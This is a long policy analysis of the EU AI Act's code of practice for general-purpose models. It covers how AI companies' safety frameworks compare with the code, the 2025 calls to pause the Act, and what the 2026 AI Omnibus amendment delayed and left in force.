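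| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The criteria behind these figures come from a risk management model that Campos and others had proposed, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Campos said in his talk that the code had largely improved on that model. The two therefore overlap, but a company could follow the code and still score poorly, so the figures don't measure compliance with it. The researchers scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

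Several of the weakest results concern things the code asks for. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, and few outsiders could have noticed without a record of the changes.

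In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published tables comparing leading developers' policies with the code's measures on risk identification, safeguards and governance. The dates of those policies limit what the comparison can show about the code's influence. OpenAI's policy dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the code was final, and Meta's came out four days after the final version. Only xAI's August policy and Google's September policy could have drawn much on the final text.

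Another table from the Future of Life Institute is more useful because it covers tests of particular models, specifically outside evaluations before release. It is based partly on companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access for one tester |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not given |
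| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR and the US and UK government institutes | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

All four signatories in the table used outside testers, and so did Z.ai, which had not signed. But among the signatories' models, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the duties began to apply. OpenAI gave some testers a version of GPT-5 without safety training or filters, in line with the code's recommendation that testers get a version with the fewest safeguards. The longest access OpenAI gave was shorter than the 20 business days listed in the code as appropriate for most tests, and OpenAI had the final say on what its system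 card reported about the findings. Google switched off the safety filters for its testers but gave them no deeper access to the model.

### What companies promised in 2026

Three signatories have since published new policies. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. OpenAI's document is both the public summary of its Framework under the code and the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

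OpenAI's document shows how little a summary has to reveal about risk scenarios. The company says it develops them but publishes only short examples of what a model at each risk tier could do. In the second of its three tiers for cyber offence, for example, a model can automate either a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery of useful vulnerabilities. Campos had hoped for at least ten lines describing one scenario, so that outsiders could argue about whether the safeguards fit it. A tier description is less useful for this because it leaves out who the attacker is and how the harm comes about.

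OpenAI's summary does not include forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier. The code requires these forecasts in the full Framework, which goes to the AI Office, so omitting them from the summary is not a breach. But without them, people outside OpenAI and the AI Office cannot check later whether OpenAI predicted a dangerous capability. Google uses "alert thresholds", which are early signs that a model may be approaching a critical level of capability, but these signs come much later than a forecast would.

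Both companies promise less outside evaluation than the code requires. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and Google that it may engage outside parties "as needed". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), complains that Google did not explain when it would involve them or what information they would get. The policies are a poor guide to what the companies do, since OpenAI had already used nine groups of testers for GPT-5. The wording still matters because a company that has promised nothing can use fewer testers next time without explaining why.

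The clearest change is in security against insiders. In May 2025, ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered insiders. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk; Campos suspected that the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. Two months later, the code required every signatory to defend against insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Google's April 2026 update added protections against both, including dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for staff with sensitive access.

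OpenAI also screens its staff and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Under the same heading of insider threats, it says it runs models in isolated environments with limited outside connections. The placement fits the code's definition of insiders, which includes models as well as people.

The policies have advanced least on governance. The GovAI reviewer called Google's new governance section thin because it did not identify who could block a release or what happened when internal teams disagreed. In its summary, OpenAI names the board of its Irish subsidiary as the body that oversees systemic risk in the EU and refers readers to its older Preparedness Framework for further detail. The summary does not assign the other roles that Commitment 8 calls for.

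### A year of private conversations

The AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026, so it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with individual companies about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering companies' questions. It reported that the AI Office had been receiving information and holding these talks since 2025 to improve companies' practices, and promised that the talks would continue, and perhaps intensify, once its enforcement powers took effect. The first formal requests for information followed three weeks after the powers took effect.

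The Commission has not described what it asked of any particular company or what the company changed in response. This is normal for a supervisor, and companies probably speak more openly in private. But the dialogues were the AI Office's main means of influencing companies in the first year, and the only public evidence that they improved anything is the Commission's own statement.

The Signatory Taskforce is meant to help companies apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed web crawlers at its fourth meeting, in July 2026. Signatories are expected to let affected rightsholders receive automatic notice when a company's information about its crawlers changes.

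CADE published two accounts of a meeting's discussion of marginal-risk clauses, which make exceptions for when a competitor releases an unsafe model. In one account, such a clause lets a company consider advancing its model's capabilities, and in the other, it lets the company consider changing its approach to safety. The second version is more worrying because the company could use it to drop safeguards it had promised. The AI Office had good reason to raise the subject. Stelling and Murray had found in their scoring that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and had warned that this could lower standards across the industry. The AI Office asked for restraint, but neither account indicates that any company agreed to remove its clause.

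Some of the code's requirements were still unclear more than a year after its publication. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which offers a legal interpretation of Commitment 8 and a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibility for risk. It concentrates on the measure that defines the roles, on the grounds that "the need for clarification is greatest" there. This uncertainty may partly explain why the governance sections that Google and OpenAI published in the spring were vague, although either company could still have named who had the power to stop a release.

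### How Campos's forecast turned out

In his August 2025 talk, Campos made a "rough guess" that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the code's commitments by mid-2026, but added that the AI Office would decide. The forecast is hard to score as worded, because signatories had undertaken to follow all of the commitments from the start, yet the AI Office could not enforce any of them by mid-2026.

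The specific changes he expected are easier to test. OpenAI's framework, dated 28 May 2026, is a convenient check because it came out close to his deadline and follows the code's structure.

| Change Campos expected | OpenAI's framework | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all four compulsory risks | Covers them, but calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it | Partly |
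| Writing out risk scenarios | Mentions them and gives brief examples | Partly |
| Testing before release | Requires a set of evaluations before deployment | Yes |
| Estimating probability and severity | Does so for three of the four risks, without publishing figures | Partly |
| Setting measurable thresholds in advance | Describes tiers in words and keeps the test scores to itself | Partly |
| Holding back a model while its risk is unacceptable | Rules out deployment without further safeguards | Yes |
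| Protecting models from insiders | Lists screening, monitoring and isolation | Yes |

Three of the seven changes (43%) are plainly there. Counting each of the four partial changes as half brings the total to five out of seven (71%), close to what Campos predicted. The count is crude, since the seven items are unequal and cover one company's promises. Two of the partial results are also weak evidence against him, because he had expected companies to keep their risk estimates out of the public summaries for fear of bad publicity, and they may well have given the AI Office more information.

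He was less confident about security and doubted it would be ready by mid-2026. He read the code as requiring roughly Security Level 3 on RAND's scale. Google calls its new standard "Security Level 2+", so it doesn't claim to meet that level even on paper, and a policy can't show whether the defences work.

The forecast, the scoring and the mapping all come at least partly from the same small group at SaferAI. Their work is careful and they published their criteria, but an assessment by people who took no part in the drafting debates would be valuable.

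### The code, California and what would have happened anyway

OpenAI pointed out in July 2026 that it had kept its Preparedness Framework since 2023, and that it had tested models and brought in outside experts for years. The company has an interest in presenting itself as ahead of the law, but METR's dates and the mapping support the general point that model cards, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside evaluation would all exist without the code.

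California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, accounts for another part. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle models used only inside the company. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to Stelling and Murray's study. The code requires publication only under certain conditions, so California's law better explains why these documents are public at all. The timing supports this in Anthropic's case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company set out its plan on 19 December, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and Anthropic introduced the plan as a response to that law.

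OpenAI's framework contains traces of both laws. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Other parts come from the EU:

- **Manipulation.** California's definition does not include it. According to Marchetti, in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It returned a year later as one of the code's four compulsory risks.
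- **Updates to Model Reports.** OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It limits its promise to update these reports to models covered by the EU AI Act, and lists the same exceptions as the code.
- **Responsibility in Europe.** The Irish board's role exists because the Act makes the Irish subsidiary the provider in the EU.

These are real effects, but manipulation is also the risk OpenAI has done the least about. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on how many people use a model and for what. But the code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, and the published summary contains none.

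Google's changes are harder to attribute. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* ends its risk process with a "risk acceptance determination", the code's term for that step, which suggests that Google wrote with the code in mind. In September, two months after the code came out and before California's SB 53 was in force, Google DeepMind (2025) had already announced explicit decisions on whether risks were acceptable. Google's stronger protection against insiders has several possible causes, including the code, growing industry concern about such threats, and SB 53, which also covers insiders stealing unreleased weights.

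Where a company puts these changes may matter as much as where they came from. Google built them into its main safety policy. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" for managing serious risks and described the new document as applying parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. Anthropic also chose separate documents, which the GovAI reviewer thought unnecessary. With this approach, the code might shape a compliance document while the staff who decide on releases work from a different one. But it also lets OpenAI use its older policy to go further than the law requires, which the company says it sometimes does.

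The most important evidence would be in the Model Reports, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) confirms that the AI Office treats them as confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company has delayed a release, strengthened a filter or raised a risk estimate because of the code. The AI Office could publish totals without naming companies, such as how many reports arrived on time and how many it sent back with objections.

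## Who asked the EU to pause the rules, and on what grounds?

The campaign to postpone the AI Act peaked in June and early July 2025, while the chairs were still finishing the code. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply from 2 August 2025, and most duties for high-risk AI systems a year later. Many people who wanted to "stop the clock" did not say which deadline they meant, and their reasons often applied to only one.

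### The requests

The EU had just used a "stop-the-clock" measure to postpone rules on corporate sustainability. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, met 13 industry associations in April and collected ideas for simplifying digital law. Its summary, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), included a suggestion from stakeholders to reuse the measure for technology laws whose "compliance tools like standards are not available", and named the AI Act as an example. Poland's state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, also promoted the idea for parts of the Act when ministers met on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

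At the same meeting, the Czech deputy industry minister wanted a two-year delay for everything in the Act that did not yet apply, which then included the duties for models. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, objected that the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them.

Ulf Kristersson of Sweden was the first head of government to call for a pause, though he put it more mildly to his own parliament. In his opening statement there on 23 June, he called it confusing that the Act would take effect without common standards, according to the transcript, Sveriges riksdag's *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025). He warned that Europe could fall further behind and miss out on new products, and promised to raise this with other leaders, but did not tell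 parliament which of the Act's rules he had in mind. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) reports that his office confirmed two days later that he would raise a pause. In July he wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

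CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, was mainly concerned with the rules for AI models. It told the Commission on 5 June that the August deadline left too little time because the code and other guidance were missing. Later that month its senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, asked for a pause "to get the Act right", according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. A group of European founders and investors also cited the late code and asked for the Act to be paused until the legal position was clear (MLex, *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act*, 2025).

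The best-known request came in early July from 46 executives, whose companies included Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz (The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025)). They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition that the investment firm General Catalyst had brought together, as BeBeez reports. Their letter, quoted by Pinsent Masons, urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for "obligations on e.g. high-risk AI systems" as well as the obligations for general-purpose models. The obligations for new general-purpose models would then not have applied until August 2027.

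The full list of signatories also includes the puzzle maker Ravensburger and the sugar producer Südzucker, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. Most of the companies use AI or build products with it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs were among the few that develop general-purpose models themselves, and both later signed the code. Google, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list, but Meta and Alphabet, Google's owner, had separately urged a delay of years, according to *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters report published by Citizen Digital.

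Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, asked for much less. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech reviewing progress a year after his influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, Draghi (2025) proposed pausing only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said that the Act's first rules had caused no major complications and that codes of practice "have clarified responsibilities".

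Draghi also wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by "their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". The code's safety chapter requires companies to assess a model before release, so that they can find out whether it helps people make biological weapons before anyone uses it to do so. Taken literally, Draghi's principle would undercut the chapter's main method, even though he was content with the code itself.

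| Who asked | When (2025) | Delay requested | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish government | June | Until standards and similar tools are available | Unclear | Yes |
| Czech government | June | Two years | Yes | Yes |
| CCIA Europe | June | No fixed length | Yes | Not singled out |
| Swedish prime minister | June and July | A grace period | Not specified | Not specified, but his argument about standards points here |
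| Founders and investors | July | Until the law is clear | Yes | Yes, as part of the whole Act |
| 46 company heads | July | Two years | Yes | Yes |
| Mario Draghi | September | Until the drawbacks are better understood | No | Yes |
| Danish government | October | A pause, because standards were late | No sign of it | Yes |

### Late standards

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter on behalf of small technology firms, gives the best figures on standards. Of the 45 technical standards needed for the Act, 15 had been published, and nearly half of the 45 were unlikely to be ready by August 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had chosen the authorities that would supervise the market, and only one had a working regulatory sandbox, where companies can test a product under a regulator's guidance. The Alliance wanted the high-risk duties delayed until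 at least August 2027, and no earlier than six months after the standards, authorities and sandboxes were all in place.

This is good evidence for postponing the high-risk duties. A small company that designs hiring software based on its own reading of the law may have to redo the work when the standard appears. It can comply without a standard, but then it gets no presumption of conformity.

Opponents of a delay blamed industry for the late standards. On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They wrote that companies were mainly responsible for holding up the standards and were now using the lack of standards as a reason to stop the clock. That is a fair criticism of companies that help write standards, but a small firm with no seat on the committees still has nothing to follow.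 The Alliance's request would also let companies on the committees postpone the law by working slowly, because the duties would start only once the standards were finished. A fixed final date would largely solve this.

None of this applies to general-purpose models, for which the code serves in place of a standard. Kristersson's complaint about missing standards was therefore an argument for delaying the high-risk duties, even though reports of his position usually referred to the whole Act.

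### A late code

The code's lateness was the best argument for giving model providers more time. If the chairs had met the deadline of 2 May, companies would have had 92 days to study the text before the duties applied, instead of 23. A company planning a release for August could hardly arrange an outside evaluation in that time, since under the code 20 business days is appropriate for most tests alone.

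The code's ten-week slip justifies a delay of a few months, but the executives wanted two years. The Act already softened its August deadline by postponing fines for a year and giving providers two years to bring existing models into compliance. Providers had also been reading and commenting on drafts since November 2024. The code came out days after the executives wrote, which removed one of their main reasons for delay.

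Some critics objected to the rules themselves as well as the timetable. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the Act vague on important points, including its definition of high-risk systems and its obligations for general-purpose AI. This is an argument for guidance or amendments, since more time alone would not make the wording clearer. The executives also wanted amendments, since they asked for the two-year pause partly to allow "further simplification of the new rules".

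The groups that signed EDRi's letter worried about the link between delaying the Act and amending it. They pointed to the earlier sustainability package, which they thought had begun as simplification and ended by greatly weakening the law. They wanted the Commission to show evidence of need, carry out a full impact assessment and consult the public before proposing any change. Their fear was reasonable, because a company that expects the rules to change has little reason to prepare for the current ones, and its lack of preparation can then become an argument for another delay.

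### What compliance costs, and who pays

Companies put figures on the cost of the high-risk duties. After the Commission made its proposal, ERT, an association of heads of large European companies, published the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*. It cites the Commission's own analysis, which estimates that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 in each later year. Other studies put the initial cost at €600,000 once certification and staff are included, enough to cut such firms' profits by 30–40%.

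At the Commission's upper limits, a firm would spend €919,000 over five years, assuming that the first sum covers the first year:

€319,000 + 4 × €150,000 = €919,000

That is a heavy burden for a small company, though "up to" means that many would pay less. A 16-month delay would save the firm at most €200,000 in running costs, and it would still have to pay the initial €319,000 later. The delay would save more if standards arrived in the meantime and made compliance cheaper, so the cost argument partly depends on the argument about standards.

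The figures cover firms that develop high-risk systems, so they do not support a delay for general-purpose models. Most small European companies build on someone else's model. A two-year pause would have postponed the provider's duty to tell them about the model's abilities and limits, so firms preparing for the high-risk rules would have known less about the models inside their products. Many signatories of the executives' letter were in this position. Mistral, which develops models itself, would have benefited more directly from a pause.

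### Would a pause have helped Europe catch up?

Europe lags behind the United States and China in AI. Draghi said that in 2024 the United States produced 40 large foundation models, China 15 and the EU three, about 5% of the total. Only 13–21% of small and medium-sized European firms used AI, as did around 10% of manufacturers.

These figures don't show that the AI Act caused the lag. None of its duties applied in 2024, so it could have held developers back only by making them or their investors nervous about the future. Draghi mostly blamed problems that a pause in the Act would not have changed. He said industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that the EU's data protection law had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He also wanted to make it easier for companies to raise money and operate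 across all 27 member states.

The duties for models also apply to foreign providers. If Draghi's count is a rough guide, most of the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters expected to face the systemic-risk duties are American. Pausing these duties, the most demanding part of the model rules, would therefore have helped Europe's largest competitors more than its own industry. The Commission could have helped the few European developers near the threshold by raising it, without pausing the duties for everyone.

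Kristersson's warning about missing products is harder to dismiss, because an American company that finds the rules too burdensome can withhold a model from Europe and leave European businesses with older tools. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the code within weeks of his warning, which suggests that they did not find the rules burdensome enough to leave the market.

### From refusal to a partial pause

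The European Commission publicly rejected a pause on 4 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply. At its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He said the deadlines were in the law, which the Commission had to enforce.

This was a good reason why the Commission could not suspend the Act by itself, but the executives had asked it to propose a delay, which it was free to do. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, had pointed out in June that Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any change. There was almost no time left to pass an amendment before the deadline for models, but there were 13 months before the deadline for high-risk systems.

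Regnier's other answers that day were less firm. He said the Commission could discuss with companies when signatories would begin to apply the code, and mentioned the end of the year as an option. He also announced a package to simplify digital laws for later in 2025. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had recently said she would decide by late August whether to pause the rules, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. When a reporter asked whether that was still the plan, Regnier neither confirmed nor withdrew it, but he said the missing standards mattered mainly for the high-risk rules.

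At the June meeting of ministers, Virkkunen had left open a delay to parts of the Act, on the condition that the necessary standards and guidance were running late. The code and the Commission's guidelines for model providers came out in July, but the standards for high-risk systems were still missing. By August, her condition therefore gave little reason to delay the duties on model providers, but increasing reason to delay those on high-risk systems.

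Fewer prominent figures opposed a delay than objected to weakening the code. Legislators' best-known protest, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* of March, concerned weakened safeguards, not a delay. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen in June concentrated on transparency and testing. Zenner did object to backing down, telling Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem to give up its plans at the first "little bit of opposition". He also said that the Commission was "heavily divided", with rival camps giving the press different accounts, which may explain why its statements that summer were hard to reconcile.

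By September the Commission was choosing its words more carefully. Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee on the 22nd that there would be no "overall moratorium", which left room for a partial one (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). A week later the Warsaw School of Economics (SGH, 2025) described a proposal under consideration to delay enforcement of the high-risk rules by up to a year.

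Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland in July, also favoured a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, wanted one because the standards for high-risk systems were late. In an interview for Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, she asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply with them. The Commission could now expect support from the government that would lead the Council's first negotiations on a delay.

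On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) would give companies up to 16 more months, moving duties due in August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. This was close to what the small firms' alliance had asked for, and the final date reduced the incentive to work slowly on standards. The Commission estimated that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure includes savings from changes to the data and cybersecurity rules as well as from the delay.

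The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' organization, liked the proposal but did not think it was enough (Svenskt Näringsliv, 2025). It called postponement a way to avoid rules that were unworkable in practice, but said this settled only when the rules would apply and left unresolved how they would fit with the EU's other digital laws.

The 46 executives had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. The Commission offered at most 16 months on one and no postponement of the core duties for general-purpose models. Lobbying and support from successive Council presidencies probably help explain why it proposed a delay, but the state of the guidance better explains which rules it chose to delay. The model duties had applied since August, and most of the leading developers had signed a code that set out how to comply. Pausing those duties would have released them from commitments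 they had already accepted.

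## What did the 2026 amending law delay, and what did it leave in force?

The AI Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months. It left in place the duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission could begin enforcing them on the original date. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

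### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in November 2025, set only a latest date for the high-risk duties to start. The Commission would first decide that enough standards and guidance were available, and the duties would start after a transition period. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives this period as six or 12 months, depending on the type of system. Companies would not have had to comply before the standards existed, but some might have had only six months' notice. Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates.

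The Council agreed its negotiating position in March 2026. It kept the main thrust of the proposal but added the fixed dates and a ban on certain AI-generated sexual images, according to CDE Almería's *El Consejo acuerda una postura para simplificar las normas sobre inteligencia artificial*. Spain suggested the ban. Belgium supported its aim but warned, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that it should not delay the rest of the law. Parliament also wanted a ban. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

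Both sides expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they still disagreed about AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Parliament wanted such products to follow those laws instead of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The deal of 7 May allowed this only for machinery. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law, and they have to apply by August 2028.

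Member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament approved it on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and the Council completed the adoption on 29 June. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March while opposition had risen by only 12, so most of the members who disliked the compromise abstained rather than voting against it.

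### Old and new dates

| Duty or power | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
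| Marking of AI-generated content by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties, including by fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

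The marking rule requires providers to label AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form. The Commission wanted to give existing systems until February 2027 to comply, and the Council agreed. Parliament wanted November 2026, and the negotiators settled on December 2026.

The original Act already set a 2030 deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities use, if those systems are on the market before the high-risk duties begin. Cooley, another law firm, misleadingly lists this deadline as a delay from 2026 to 2030.

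For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus moved this cut-off along with the starting date. Suppose that in October 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Now the program is exempt until the company significantly changes its design, and a single copy sold before 2 December 2027 exempts all later copies. If the company intends the program for public authorities, it still has to comply by August 2030.

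Many of these exemptions may be short, because software companies change their products often. But the rule gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. The Act is stricter with general-purpose models, because those released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 even if they have not changed.

### New bans and a larger role for the AI Office

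The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Neither was in the Commission's proposal.

A provider breaks the new rules by putting a system on the market for either purpose. It also breaks them if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rules only if it uses the system to make this material.

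The bans partly address an objection from children's rights groups and others that a draft of the code treated both kinds of material as optional concerns. The final code still lets companies disregard them, but the bans are mandatory for finished systems, whether or not the provider has signed the code.

The AI Office could already supervise a system that a company had built on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for most of these systems, including those where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office supervises it. If an unrelated firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities also still supervise most systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and finance.

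The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If Grok produced non-consensual intimate images on X again, the case would go to the AI Office on both grounds, and the Office could rely on an explicit ban.

Central supervision makes sense for such cases because a dangerous answer from a chatbot may result from the model, the product built around it, or both. One authority can now examine the model and the product together. This also gives the AI Office much more work. The law requires the Office to have adequate resources but does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

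### The articles on models and codes

Legislators did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties of model providers, or the article on fines for those providers. In the article that sets the Act's timetable, they rewrote the points on bans and high-risk systems but kept the one on general-purpose models.

Legislators removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, as the Commission had suggested. This was the only change they made to the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. According to the amending regulation's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect", so a formal act of approval is not strictly necessary.

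The loss of this power makes little difference to companies that have signed the code, since the Commission had accepted the code as adequate without using the power. It matters more to Meta and other companies that refused to sign, because the Commission can no longer make the code generally valid.

The amending law also lets model developers process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in their models. This makes it easier to test a model for discrimination, but the new article does not require such testing, and the code left discrimination off its list of risks that developers must assess.

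The other change is in the rules for high-risk AI systems. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and other help it will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The duty is part of the postponed high-risk rules, so the delay benefits model developers too.

### Why legislators spared the model duties

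The reasons legislators gave for the delay apply only to high-risk systems. They wrote that standards and other guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Model providers faced neither problem, because they could use the code in place of a standard and the Commission alone supervises their compliance.

The European Commission's original proposal is consistent with this explanation. The Commission named the code first among the initiatives that "build clarity" about the rules. The model duties would also have met the test the Commission proposed for starting the high-risk duties.

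Another factor was that the model duties were "already applicable", as the Commission put it, so postponing them would have rewarded companies that had put off complying. This does not fully explain the outcome, because fines for model providers were not due to start until August 2026, and legislators could have postponed enforcement without suspending the duties. The existence of the code and a single supervisor better explains why they kept that date.

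The small number of companies affected probably also helped keep the systemic-risk duties in force, though the evidence is indirect. Most of the relief in the Omnibus is for small and medium-sized businesses, and legislators extended some of it to slightly larger firms. Postponing the systemic-risk duties would have done little for these businesses, because the duties are meant for only a handful of developers. But the small number alone is unlikely to have protected the rules, since those developers are among the world's largest companies and other large businesses had also lobbied for a pause on the model duties.

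Political alarm over the new dangers of 2026 probably doesn't explain why the amending law left the model duties alone, because the Commission had already left them out of its proposal in November 2025. Later events might have discouraged Parliament and the Council from adding them, but the preamble to the final law does not mention dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The development it cites is the spread of AI systems that produce sexual images, which explains the new bans but not the decision on the model duties.

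### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of the Omnibus argued that companies needed legal certainty. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, told the European Parliament that the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". His colleague Arba Kokalari said, "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara's description is more accurate, since the law did not pause the duties for general-purpose AI models, the older bans or the start of the Commission's enforcement.

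The groups that signed EDRi's July 2025 letter wanted a full impact assessment before any change to the Act, but the Commission did not carry one out. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. That claim is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council later chose fixed dates over a conditional start, and these options have different consequences for businesses and for the people the rules protect.

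The Commission also expected that its proposal would not affect how well the Act protects fundamental rights. It reasoned that the amendments would not change which systems the Act regulates or what it requires of them. But if an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job in 2027, that person will not have the protection that the high-risk rules would have given. Under the final law, some systems released before the new date may also stay exempt for years.

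The strongest argument for the delay is that companies could not have complied properly in August 2026 because standards and authorities were missing, so keeping the date would have protected people less than it seemed to. That justifies a delay, but it is a weaker reason for extending the exemption for existing products, because legislators could have postponed the duties and still required products released during the delay to comply once it ended.

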